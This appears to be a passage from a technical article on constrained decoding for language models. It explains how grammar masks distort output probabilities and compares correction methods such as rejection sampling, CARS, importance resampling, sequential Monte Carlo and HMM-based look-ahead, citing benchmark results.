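The same log also gives the KL divergence between masked sampling $Q$ and the exact conditional distribution:

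$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid L)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log \tfrac{1}{W}\right] - \log\tfrac{1}{Z}$$

The first term on the right is the average projection tax. Subtracting $\log(1/Z)$ removes the part that no method can avoid if it guarantees the format.

| Example | Valid fraction | Effective size of 100 samples | KL(masked ‖ exact) | KL(exact ‖ masked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five bits | 0.53 | 56 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
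| five bits after an improbable brace | 0.00053 | 56 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| approval | 0.157 | 33 | 1.58 | 0.98 |

The two KL columns differ because each averages over the outputs of the distribution named first. KL(masked ‖ exact) is high when masking often returns outputs that exact conditioning almost never would, and KL(exact ‖ masked) is high when masking rarely returns outputs that are likely under exact conditioning.

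*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a two-token example in which the two directions of KL divergence differ widely. The model chooses between two first tokens. Both continuations are valid after one of them, but only one is valid after the other, and it has a tiny probability. If the model picks each first token half the time and the tiny probability is one in a million, masking produces the unlikely output half the time, whereas exact conditioning would produce it about once in a million draws. KL(exact ‖ masked) is then only 0.69, while KL(masked ‖ exact) is 6.2. A developer needs KL(masked ‖ exact) to find out whether a system returns answers that the model would hardly ever give.

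*The Parser Already Knows* reports KL(exact ‖ masked). For each grammar, it draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the 2023 model Mistral 7B and keeps the valid ones. It then computes each output's probability under the model and under masking, and rescales each set to sum to one. Across 14 small grammars for bit operations, the divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so a result for one grammar is weak evidence about another.

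This method leaves out any output that the model didn't produce unaided, so a small sample can miss the distortion entirely. In the five-bit example, a sample of 20 unconstrained strings has a 53% chance of not including `00000`. The other valid strings are all equally likely under both distributions, so the measured divergence is then zero, even though masking returns `00000` half the time. *The Parser Already Knows* found a similar effect with real models. ASAp, a repeated-sampling method by Park and colleagues, looked competitive when the estimate used few distinct outputs, but had the highest divergence on three of four grammars when the estimate used more.

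Parys and colleagues worked in the other direction, comparing 100 samples from each method with the unconstrained model. Even exact methods scored above zero, partly because of sampling noise and partly because any comparison with the unconstrained model includes the fixed term $\log(1/Z)$. The difference between two methods is therefore easier to interpret than a ratio such as "3.2 times lower". More samples reduce the noise but not the bias from masking. In the problem where 2 of 500 outputs were valid, the divergence did not fall no matter how many masked samples the researchers drew.

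### Log-probabilities before and after the mask

Many interfaces can return the log-probability of each chosen token. Before the mask, this number measures how likely the model was to write the token. After the mask, it measures how likely the sampler was to pick it from the allowed tokens:

$$\log q(y_t) = \log p(y_t) - \log Z_t$$

The token " objection" has a probability of 0.01 before the mask and 1 after it. A program that treats the second figure as the model's confidence will rate the token as certain, even though the mask forced it.

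The probabilities a server returns depend on where in the sampling process it reads them. vLLM applies the grammar mask before its sampler starts, so any log-probability the sampler computes should already include the mask, even if the server calculates it before applying the temperature. By default, llama.cpp leaves the sampler's list of candidates unmasked if the first draw was legal and masks it if it has to draw again, so a program that reads probabilities from this list would get a mixture of masked and unmasked values.

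To check whether a particular server reports probabilities from before or after the mask, a developer can turn on the JSON constraint without mentioning JSON in the prompt and request the most probable alternatives for the first token. If words such as `Sure` appear with ordinary probabilities, the server calculated them before applying the mask. If every listed alternative is a legal way to begin a JSON object, it probably calculated them afterward.

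You can also bound the allowed mass when an interface shows only a few unmasked alternatives. The total probability of the legal ones shown is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the forbidden ones shown is an upper bound. In the case from Parys and colleagues, the probabilities of the forbidden alternatives `(set` and `(check` alone show that the allowed mass was at most 64.3%.

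With an open model, the developer can also run a finished output through the network again without the mask. Subtracting the whole output's masked log-probability from its unmasked log-probability gives the logarithm of its path weight. This also works for engines that insert forced text without running the model, as long as the second run uses the same tokens.

### Outputs that never end

Parys et al. and Dang et al. both describe masked models that keep opening brackets and never close them. The grammar allows each new bracket because a longer text could still close them all. White space can cause the same failure. JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between its symbols, so a grammar that follows the standard lets a model print line breaks until it reaches the token limit.

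The allowed mass may be high for most of such a run. If the model would start with a sentence when unconstrained, a line break may be its most probable legal token, and the allowed mass at that point is low. After twenty line breaks, the model gives another one a high probability, and the allowed mass rises towards 1. The signs of such a run are a low allowed mass at the start, followed by many tokens that bring the parser no closer to a complete output. Models can also loop without any constraint, so running the same prompt unmasked helps show whether the grammar is the cause.

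A run that stops at the token limit may just have needed more tokens. Dang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 128 tokens for a function call in JSON. About 95% of the outputs were valid with an ordinary mask, even when the software developed sixteen partial outputs in parallel, and all were valid with a mask that also took the number of remaining tokens into account. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, set deliberately tight limits and found that accounting for the remaining tokens raised the number of valid outputs from 3 of 90 to all 90.

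Raising the token limit shows whether an output was cut off because it needed more tokens or because the model was looping, since only the first kind will then finish. A mask that counts tokens prevents incomplete outputs in both cases, but it may cut an answer short. When it does, the probability the model gives to allowed tokens drops near the end of the budget, where the mask starts to force the output to close.

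### Forced tokens and invented values

Long runs of forced tokens are normal in JSON. In Asadulaev's six extraction tasks, the engine wrote 31% of the tokens without running the model, and the outputs still contained all 45 facts from the source texts. Zhang and colleagues measure how much choice a mask leaves by summing $\log_2$ of the number of allowed tokens at each step, so a forced token adds zero. This count ignores the model's probabilities, so it can't distinguish a field name that the model would have written anyway from " objection". The allowed mass does distinguish them, because it is near 1 for the field name and 0.01 for " objection".

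An unexpected increase in output length is another clue. In *The Parser Already Knows*, adding a small correction for future validity to plain masking cut generation time from 2.97 to 2.52 seconds per output, even though the correction added work at every token. According to the paper, this is probably because plain masking sometimes commits to a token that requires a longer ending.

Invented values are harder to detect. Suppose a schema requires a phone number and the source text has none. If the schema accepts only digits, the allowed mass should drop at the start of the value, with `null` or a word like "unknown" as the most probable forbidden token. If it accepts any string, the model may write a made-up number while the allowed mass stays near 1. Getting the same value in an unmasked run suggests that the mask didn't cause the model to invent it. A later section discusses how to change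 the schema.

In the equation example from Reddy and colleagues, the model under the mask gave the wrong answer, 27, a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest over candidates such as 6, 28 and 84. The field accepted any of these, so its allowed mass could not have exposed the error. The spread was a warning that repeated sampling would have shown as disagreement between answers, though a hard question can produce the same spread without a mask.

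### Confident labels

A program that sorts messages might allow only the labels `billing` and `technical`. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.0018 and 0.0002, masking rescales these to 0.90 and 0.10. A model that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 before masking ends up with the same probabilities. The allowed mass, which is the total probability of the allowed labels before masking, is 0.002 in the first case and 1 in the second.

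NOT JEV's *local decisions in your browser*, a demonstration that scores labels in this way, includes a notice that the scores cover only the options shown and are not calibrated, so labels scored at 90% may not be correct 90% of the time. Entropy has the same limitation. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) measured consistently lower entropy with a mask than without one, as expected when the mask removes most of the options.

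A low allowed mass at a label doesn't always mean that none of the permitted labels matches the model's answer. The most probable forbidden token can also help identify the cause. `This` suggests that the model would have started a sentence. ` Billing`, with a leading space and a capital letter, suggests that it would have written a permitted label in a different spelling. `Refund` may mean that the list lacks a category.

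The model may also just be wrong. In InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090*, Qwen3.6-27B classified 47 messages by choosing one of four scored labels for each of three fields. All 47 results were valid, but only 21 had all three labels right. When the model wrote its answers as JSON instead, it got 23 right, so label scoring caused few of the errors, if any. The label probabilities were identical to nine decimal places in every pass, but repeatable probabilities can still favor the wrong label.

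## Correcting the odds by drawing more samples

When path weights differ widely between outputs, the software can bring the odds closer to the exact conditional distribution by generating more text than it returns. The amount of extra text depends mainly on the valid fraction and on whether the developer needs exact odds or can accept an approximation.

### Rejection sampling and its price

Every output that rejection sampling returns, including the first, is an exact sample from the model's distribution over valid outputs. In the approval example, where the valid fraction $Z$ is 0.157, getting one valid output takes 1/0.157, or about 6.4, draws on average. The probability that $N$ draws all fail is $(1-Z)^N$, so twenty draws all fail about 3% of the time. For the problem where 2 of 500 outputs were valid, one valid output takes about 250 draws on average, and a hundred take about 25,000.

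Drawing more samples often takes less computation than these figures suggest, because the software can abandon a draw as soon as the text stops being a valid prefix. A draw that opens with `Sure`, for example, can be abandoned after one token. The draws can also run in parallel, but the software should fix their order in advance and return the first valid one in that order, because returning whichever valid draw finishes first would favour short outputs.

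Rejection sampling can match or beat more complex methods when a high fraction of the model's outputs are valid. Parys and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 1,034 questions into SQL. Rejection sampling needed about two draws per question, and 57.6% of its queries returned the right result, compared with 52.5% under a mask. But the same model could not produce 100 valid XML test files in 2,000 draws. Plain rejection sampling makes no use of failed draws, so a model that has just failed by opening with `Sure` is equally likely to do so on the next draw.

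### Storing what earlier draws revealed

ASAp, the 2024 method from Park and colleagues, keeps the grammar mask but adds a running estimate $\tilde F$ of future validity. The estimate starts at 1 for every prefix the grammar allows, so the first draw is ordinary masked sampling. After each draw, ASAp works backwards from the end of the output and updates every prefix $x$ along the way:

$$\tilde F(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\,\tilde F(x\,v)$$

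Illegal tokens count as zero in this sum. On the next draw, the software multiplies each token's probability by the estimate for the prefix that token would create.

In the five-bit example, the sampler behaves like plain masking until it first draws `00000`, which takes two draws on average. That draw lowers the estimate after a 0 from 1 to its true value, 1/16. The estimate after a 1 was already right, because every string that starts with 1 is valid. With both estimates correct, the sampler is exact from then on and returns `00000` with probability 1/17.

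Park and colleagues prove that the estimate never falls below the true future validity and converges to it as the number of samples grows. The odds have no such guarantee after a finite number of samples, and an update can make them less accurate. In the approval example, masking returns "Yes, with changes" 30% of the time. If that happens on the first draw, ASAp lowers its estimate after "Yes" to 0.5 but keeps its estimate after "No" at 1. The probability of "No objection" on the next draw then rises from 70% to 82%, although the exact probability is 4.5%.

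The results were mixed. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 programs per problem from Mistral 7B. On one text-processing problem, 1,588 of ASAp's programs were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. On another, which asked for a program that turns names into initials, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. Both methods were still far from the exact distribution on that problem, and masking happened to favour the most likely program. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* later tested both methods on a SQLite problem and found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the exact distribution than 100 masked ones. ASAp now matters mainly as the starting point for better methods.

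Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues presented in 2026, stores similar information but again allows draws to fail. It keeps a tree of prefixes that cannot lead to a valid output. It samples from the model with those prefixes removed and discards any output that still breaks the grammar. Removing invalid prefixes divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so the odds between valid outputs never change. CARS is therefore exact from the first output, however little the tree contains.

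Parys and colleagues illustrate the gain with a grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as `1+0+1`. Suppose the model has just produced `0++`. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, stores only this failed opening, whose probability is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.09. But the draw also revealed the model's probabilities for every illegal alternative along the way. The model had put 0.3 on illegal first tokens. After `0`, which has a probability of 0.45, it had put 0.55 on illegal tokens. CARS removes all of this at once:

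$$0.3 + 0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 0.64$$

(Parys and colleagues give it as 0.63.) On the next draw, every valid sum is about 2.8 times as likely as before, compared with 1.1 times under the older method. Successful draws also add to the tree. In the approval example, the acceptance rate starts at 16%, rises to 51% after a draw passes through "No", and reaches 100% after another passes through "Yes".

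The table shows how many draws Llama 3.1 8B needed to produce 100 valid outputs. "First token only" is a simplified version of CARS that removes only illegal opening tokens.

| Task | Rejection | Adaptive rejection | First token only | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 601 | 130 |
| XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 893 | 440 |
| SQL test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,004 |
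| molecules | 793 | 220 | 765 | 183 |

The test files were seeds for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by repeatedly altering valid inputs and running the target software on them. With JSON files from CARS, an hour of fuzzing reached 3,230 lines of the target's code, compared with 2,870 for files generated with masking. For XML, the figures were 7,984 and 7,117. Files from the first-token version, which samples from the same exact distribution as CARS, reached 3,120 lines on JSON. A gap of about a hundred lines can therefore arise without any difference in the odds, but the gap between CARS and masking is larger.

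On the molecule task, 87% of the CARS outputs were chemically valid, compared with 70% of those produced with masking. The grammar did not cover every rule of chemistry, so an output could satisfy it and still be invalid. On the SQL questions, CARS matched the accuracy of plain rejection sampling, as an exact method should, but used 1.11 draws per question instead of 2.06.

CARS has no limit on the number of draws it may need. It needs many when the grammar requires something the model almost never writes, far into the output. If a particular token must appear at position 20, the model can write the first 19 tokens in a huge number of ways, and each failed draw rules out only one of them. When Parys and colleagues required every SQL test file to contain an unusual timeout command, fewer than 0.1% of CARS draws succeeded.

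With the grammar written into the prompt, the first-token version produced its 100 SQL files from Llama in about 1,560 draws, while CARS used all 2,000 draws it was allowed. This is puzzling because CARS removes everything the first-token version removes. Chance or a fault in the test seems a more likely explanation than the method itself.

The tree took about 4% of the running time. It used a median of 431 megabytes of memory, but 285 gigabytes for one planning task. Parys and colleagues prove that the expected gain from each further draw never increases. The software can therefore stop adding to the tree after, say, 100 draws and keep sampling from it, and the sampling remains exact. Each new prompt needs a new tree because the prompt changes the model's probabilities.

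### Weighting masked outputs

If valid outputs are too rare for any kind of rejection, the software can start from masked outputs, which are always valid, and correct their odds afterwards. Importance resampling generates $N$ masked outputs and returns one of them at random, with probabilities in proportion to their path weights:

$$\Pr(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{W(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} W(y_j)}$$

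This second draw favours the outputs that masking made too rare. In the approval example, where the weights are 0.5 and 0.01, the method returns "No objection" 50% of the time with $N = 2$, 8.4% with $N = 10$ and 4.6% with $N = 100$, close to the exact 4.5%.

Some bias remains at every finite $N$. If all ten masked outputs are "No objection", which happens 2.8% of the time, the method can return nothing else. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both describe such estimates as consistent but biased, meaning they converge to the right distribution only as $N$ grows.

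Loula and colleagues note that the number of outputs needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the exact distribution and masked sampling. In the approval example this divergence is only 0.98, so a few dozen outputs are plenty. A divergence of 7 would require on the order of $e^7$, or about 1,100.

A different use of the path weight makes masked sampling exact. The software generates one masked output and accepts it with a probability equal to its path weight. Since masking produces $y$ with probability $P(y)/W(y)$, the chance of producing and accepting it is

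$$\frac{P(y)}{W(y)} \cdot W(y) = P(y)$$

This is the same as in rejection sampling, and so is the average number of draws, $1/Z$. Unlike in rejection sampling, every discarded draw is a valid output, so the software can fall back on weighting when it runs out of time. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* combines the two steps in a method called DISC. After $K$ rejections, DISC generates $K$ new masked outputs and samples one in proportion to its weight.

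With $K = 10$ in the approval example, DISC accepts an exact output 82% of the time. Counting the fallback, it returns "No objection" 5.2% of the time and uses 7.0 draws on average. The paper proves that the error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, while the average number of draws stays below $3.72/Z$. DISC was developed for picking entries from catalogues of about five million items, where listing and scoring every valid output is impractical.

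### Dropping bad outputs before they are finished

Importance resampling completes every output before it compares them, even those that ran into trouble at the second token. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares them while they are still growing. Lew and colleagues proposed it for steering large language models in 2023, at a computational cost similar to beam search. In the version from Loula and colleagues, $N$ partial outputs, called particles, start with equal weights and go through three steps at each token:

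1. Extend every unfinished particle by one token under the mask.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the allowed mass at that step.
3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold such as $N/3$, draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then give them all the same weight.

Take the form whose city field allowed only Paris and Santiago when the prompt was about San Francisco. Suppose eight of ten particles start with `San` and two with `Paris`. One step later, the mask blocks ` Francisco` and the eight weights collapse. Resampling then fills most of the ten places with copies of the Paris particles. The copies continue independently, so the computation goes into ten versions of the rest of the form instead of two. (Paris is still the wrong city, but the schema permits nothing better.)

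SMC cannot recover an option that no particle has chosen, so if all ten start with `San`, `Paris` is lost. Copies also share their opening, so ten particles may contain much less variety than ten independent outputs. Resampling can also discard a particle unfairly because it reaches an improbable but unavoidable token before the others do. For Python programs, Loula and colleagues therefore compared particles after each complete line rather than each token. As with importance resampling, the odds are only approximate for a finite number of particles, and the method gives the developer no way to determine how many are enough.

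Their system can also use checks that are too slow for a mask, such as running a half-written program on a test case. A particle that fails gets a weight of zero. The table shows what each addition contributed with ten particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to known drugs on a scale from 0 to 1. The data science task had no grammar because the model reliably wrote well-formed Python.

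| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| mask, weights and slow check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| the same with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Only the step from "mask" to "mask and weights" isolates the distortion from masking. It adds about four points on SQL and nothing on planning goals. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest. Most of the improvement on the other tasks came from the slow checks, which add information about whether an answer works, and from resampling, which makes better use of that information. The overall gain of SMC over masking is therefore weak evidence that restoring the model's odds improves answers.

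Using ten particles means generating roughly ten times as much text, although a GPU can process the particles together. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance weighting did with ten times as many particles. Better predictions of whether a partial output will end up valid reduce the number of particles needed even further, as Dang and colleagues show with a method described in the next section.

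### When checking even one token is slow

Both kinds of weighting need the allowed mass at every step, which a grammar engine gets from the full mask. But if the constraint is an ordinary piece of code, such as a function that checks an unfinished molecule, computing the mask means calling that function for every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), from Lipkin and colleagues, usually needs only two or three calls:

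1. Draw a token from the model's unmasked probabilities and check it.
2. If it is illegal, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The first legal token goes into the output.
3. Continue drawing in the same way until a legal token comes up a second time. It may be the same one.
4. Estimate the allowed mass from the illegal tokens found.

The legal token in step 2 has the same distribution as under a full mask, since removing illegal tokens leaves the odds between legal ones unchanged. The estimate is

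$$\hat Z_t = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the illegal tokens removed before the first legal one, and $n$ counts all the illegal tokens removed in both rounds.

In the field that allows `true`, `false` and `null`, those three values have a total probability of 0.20, while the model gives `yes` 0.50 and `probably` 0.30. If the software draws `yes`, `true`, `probably` and `true`, in that order, it estimates the allowed total as (1 − 0.50) / 3, or about 0.17. Single estimates range from 0.07 to 1, but their average over all possible runs is exactly 0.20. SMC works as long as the estimates are right on average, so it can use them in place of the exact total.

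On a pattern-matching task, finding legal tokens this way took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary. That is about 50 times faster, but the full check used a general-purpose pattern checker that ran on one token after another. The result is weak evidence of how AWRS compares with engines such as XGrammar, which do most of this work in advance. AWRS is faster with better models because they produce fewer illegal tokens and so need fewer repeat draws.

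Lipkin and colleagues then compared a single masked output with five particles in SMC and with ten unconstrained outputs from which they discarded the invalid ones. Each cell gives the score and the time per example:

| Task | One masked output | SMC with AWRS | Ten free outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.569 (1.1 s) | 0.608 (5.3 s) | 0.600 (2.8 s) |
| JSON | 0.781 (3.8 s) | 0.903 (10.5 s) | 0.845 (6.2 s) |
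| planning goals | 0.180 (0.8 s) | 0.528 (2.6 s) | 0.205 (4.6 s) |
| molecules | 0.568 (0.6 s) | 0.568 (1.5 s) | 0.539 (2.0 s) |
| patterns | 0.993 (0.1 s) | 0.990 (0.4 s) | 0.781 (0.3 s) |

The weights made no difference for molecules and patterns, where the check allowed a prefix only if some valid output began with it. The JSON check could detect some schema violations only after the document was complete, which is why a "masked" output was valid just 78% of the time. Much of the gain on JSON probably came from making up for this loose check, which a proper grammar engine would do with less computation. On SQL, discarding invalid outputs gave nearly the same accuracy in about half the time.

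When Parys and colleagues tried AWRS with ten particles on their fuzzing grammars, it could not finish a single output within the memory and time they had.

### Revising one output repeatedly

SMC has to keep all its particles in memory at once. A Markov chain needs only one output at a time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* begins with a masked output $w$ and then repeats the same step $k$ times. It cuts the output at a random position, keeps the part before the cut and generates a new ending under the mask. The result is a candidate $w'$, which replaces $w$ with probability

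$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

where $q(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$. This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard tool in statistics. It needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, so the unknown valid fraction cancels out.

The simplest variant always cuts at the start, so each candidate is a fresh masked output. The fraction in the formula then reduces to $W(w')/W(w)$, the ratio of the path weights. In the approval example, the chain always accepts a change from "No objection" to "Yes, with changes" but accepts the reverse only 2% of the time. The probability of "No objection" falls from 70% to 49% after one step and to 6.0% after ten.

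Every output is valid, and the paper proves that another step never moves the chain's distribution farther from the exact one, provided that the cut can fall at the very start. ASAp has no such guarantee. But the proof doesn't show how far the chain's distribution still is from the exact one after $k$ steps, so the developer has to choose $k$ by experiment.

The paper tested the chain on Park and colleagues' problems with Llama 3.1 8B. After ten steps, the average divergence was 5.1 times lower than under masking for the variant that always restarts, and 2.1 times lower for the one that cuts at a uniformly random position. In fuzzing, the best results came from a variant that prefers to cut where the model was uncertain. The figures are the percentage of the target's code branches that ran:

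| Seeds | SQLite | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| masked outputs | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| chain, 2 steps | 30.0% | 12.1% |
| chain, 5 steps | 32.7% | 12.6% |
| chain, 10 steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

Five steps gave most of the benefit. However, the variant with the best SQLite coverage was also furthest from the exact distribution, though the differences were small. The paper suggests that cutting and rewriting produces related variants, which happen to suit fuzzing. The experiments also used a nucleus threshold of 0.9, which stops the sampler from proposing some valid outputs, so the convergence proof doesn't apply to the model's full distribution.

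Parys and colleagues later compared a ten-step chain with CARS. On the SQL questions, accuracy was 56.9% for the chain and 57.8% for CARS, a difference within the margin of error. Fuzzing coverage was also mostly similar. But the chain needed about ten generations per output, while CARS needed 1.1 on SQL and 1.3 to 10 on the test files. The chain's steps also have to run one after another, so a user who wants a single answer has to wait for all ten.

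### Choosing a method

The approval example allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Outputs generated | "No objection" |
|---|---|---|
| masking | 1 | 70% |
| importance resampling | 10 | 8.4% |
| Markov chain, ten restarts | 11 | 6.0% |
| DISC, $K$ = 10 | 7.0 on average | 5.2% |
| rejection sampling | 6.4 on average | 4.5% |

Plain rejection sampling takes the least computation here and is the only exact correction in the table, even though the model follows the format only 16% of the time. The ranking changes if both answers must start with a brace that the model gives a probability of 0.001. Rejection sampling then needs about 6,400 draws, while importance resampling and the chain work as before, because the brace doesn't change the odds between the two answers. CARS also handles this case, because its first draw shows that nearly every opening token is illegal.

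It makes sense to estimate the valid fraction first, using the path weights of a few dozen masked outputs. If it is above one half, rejection sampling takes fewer than two draws on average and needs no special software. An interactive program should still cap the number of attempts and have a fallback. In the approval example, returning a single masked output after ten failures would raise the share of "No objection" to 16%, three times as much as with DISC's weighted choice.

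For many outputs from one prompt, such as test data or candidate molecules, CARS is the natural choice because each draw reduces the computation needed for the next. If the acceptance rate stays well below 1% over the first hundred or so draws, a Markov chain or SMC will return valid outputs in a predictable time, but with odds that are only approximately right.

The speed of the validity check matters as much as the number of outputs. A grammar engine computes full masks quickly, and any of these methods can use them. When the only available check is slow but works on unfinished text, AWRS avoids most of the calls to it. A check that works only on finished outputs, such as a complete test suite, can't guide generation. The software can only use it to discard invalid outputs or set their weights to zero.

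A developer who wants one good answer rather than a representative sample can group outputs with the same meaning, add up the weights in each group, and return an answer from the heaviest group. Loula and colleagues grouped outputs this way and measured the correlation between a group's share of the total weight and its correctness. It was 0.81 on SQL, so the method is sensible there, but at most 0.37 on the data science task, where the method would be much less reliable.

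All of these methods need extra computation for every new prompt to improve the odds. A service that handles millions of prompts with the same grammar may use less computation overall by training the model once instead. On two of three tasks, Tuccio and colleagues' trained models matched or beat importance sampling and SMC, which used ten times as much generation.

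## Correcting the odds by learning in advance

Training the model under the mask, as Tuccio and colleagues do, is one way to make the correction once instead of at every request. Another way leaves the model unchanged and trains a small helper to estimate future validity, the probability that a prefix will end in a valid output. The software multiplies each token's probability by the estimate, as the exact next-token rule requires. This improves the odds in a single pass, to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

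### A simpler model that can be summed

As an earlier section explained, a neural network can't feasibly compute the sum over all valid continuations, but a model with limited memory can do so easily. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use such a model in a system called Ctrl-G. They sample text from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to imitate it. A hidden Markov model assumes that every token comes from one of a fixed number of unobserved states. Each state has its own token probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one.

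Their example constraint is that the phrase "gets cold" must appear somewhere in the text. A finite automaton with three states can check this:

| State | On `gets` | On `cold` | On any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: phrase not started | go to B | stay | stay |
| B: last word was `gets` | stay | go to C | go to A |
| C: phrase found | stay | stay | stay |

Let $F_r(z, s)$ be the probability of ending in C when $r$ tokens are left, the hidden state is $z$ and the automaton is in state $s$. With no tokens left, it is 1 in state C and 0 elsewhere. Every other value follows from the row before it:

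$$F_r(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_v p(v \mid z')\, F_{r-1}(z', \delta(s, v))$$

Here $\delta(s, v)$ is the automaton's state after reading token $v$. As a small example with invented numbers, suppose there are two hidden states, one for text about the weather and one for everything else. The weather state produces `gets` and `cold` with probability 0.3 each. The other state produces `gets` with probability 0.1 and never produces `cold`. Each hidden state persists from one token to the next with probability 0.9.

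| Tokens left | Weather, A | Weather, B | Other, A | Other, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.343 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The value 0.27 is the chance of staying with the weather (0.9) times the chance of `cold` (0.3). In state C, the probability is always 1.

Suppose the text is "By evening the air" and three tokens remain. The language model gives `is` a probability of 0.60 and `gets` 0.05. If the hidden state is certain to be weather, the software multiplies these by 0.073 and 0.343, the values for two tokens remaining after this one. This reduces `is` from twelve times as likely as `gets` to about 2.6 times as likely. If only two tokens remained, the factor for `is` would be zero and the software would have to choose `gets`. In practice the hidden state is uncertain, so the software averages the factors, weighting each by the probability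 of its hidden state given the text.

An ordinary mask would leave the odds at twelve to one until the last moment and then force the phrase in. Zhang, Kung and colleagues give an example in which a sentence has to end with "in the park". Masking with the Guidance library attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment that ended in "secured.", whereas Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

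The software fills in the table before generation starts. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, the number of edges in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. A new constraint needs a new table but no new training, and the same hidden Markov model works for every constraint.

### What the look-ahead gains

For their largest experiment, Zhang, Kung and colleagues drew five million samples from TULU2-7B, a model from 2023, and used them to train a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one. Some of the 800 test cases required certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. People rated the text from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements.

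When continuations had to meet both requirements, GPT-4 met them 59% of the time and Ctrl-G always did, but the raters scored GPT-4's text higher (4.26 against 3.96). When filling gaps, GPT-4 met both requirements 27% of the time, and its text scored lower than Ctrl-G's (3.10 against 3.59). The language model inside Ctrl-G received only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so the hidden Markov model had to steer the story towards it.

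Ctrl-G guarantees that its output meets the requirements, whereas GPT-4 was only instructed to meet them, so these figures don't measure how much Ctrl-G improves on a plain mask. A comparison on CommonGen, which asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, is more relevant, although it doesn't include a plain mask either. Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference sentences. Its predecessor, GeLaTo, scored 29.0 with a smaller hidden Markov model. Both satisfied every constraint.

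Dang and colleagues ran the comparison with masking. Their method builds on Ctrl-G but stores the automaton as matrices, which lets a GPU process the whole vocabulary at once. Replacing every positive number in the table above with 1 gives their mask that counts the remaining tokens, described in an earlier section. Keeping the actual numbers adds information about how likely each ending is.

They also support nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once and are often much smaller than deterministic ones. For the SQL grammar in their tests, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states at the token level, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic automaton that Ctrl-G requires. However, an output with several accepting paths counts once for each path, which distorts the estimate.

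Dang and colleagues therefore use the estimate inside sequential Monte Carlo, where weights correct whatever error it contains. The table shows the share of SQL queries that returned the right result with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| mask that counts tokens | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| hidden Markov model added | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

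With one particle, the hidden Markov model made the queries worse. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of resampling, since a single particle cannot be corrected. Their formula also blends in the hidden Markov model's preferences among words, which are cruder than the language model's. With eight particles, almost all the gain came from counting tokens.

On function calls in JSON, the largest hidden Markov model reached 70.5% with four particles, compared with 69.7% for an ordinary mask with sixteen. Some of that difference comes from outputs that the ordinary mask left incomplete at the token limit.

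Training takes little compute, roughly two GPU hours for two million samples and up to three more to fit the model. But while an ordinary mask made generation 1.08 times slower than no constraint at all, the hidden Markov models made it 3.11 to 10.2 times slower, depending on their size. The extra time per token would offset much of what a service saved by using fewer particles.

### Predicting validity from the parser

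A hidden Markov model has to approximate the language model's whole output distribution, although the correction needs only one number per token. *The Parser Already Knows* presents SHIM, which learns to predict that number directly from the candidate token and the parser and lexer states. The grammar engine has already computed those states to build the mask.

The software trains a small classifier on 1,000 outputs drawn from the model without any constraint. It runs each output through the parser and uses every token as a training example, labeled by whether the finished output was valid. The classifier learns to predict this label. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of a valid output to the logit of each allowed token. Forbidden tokens remain blocked, so the format is still guaranteed to be valid.

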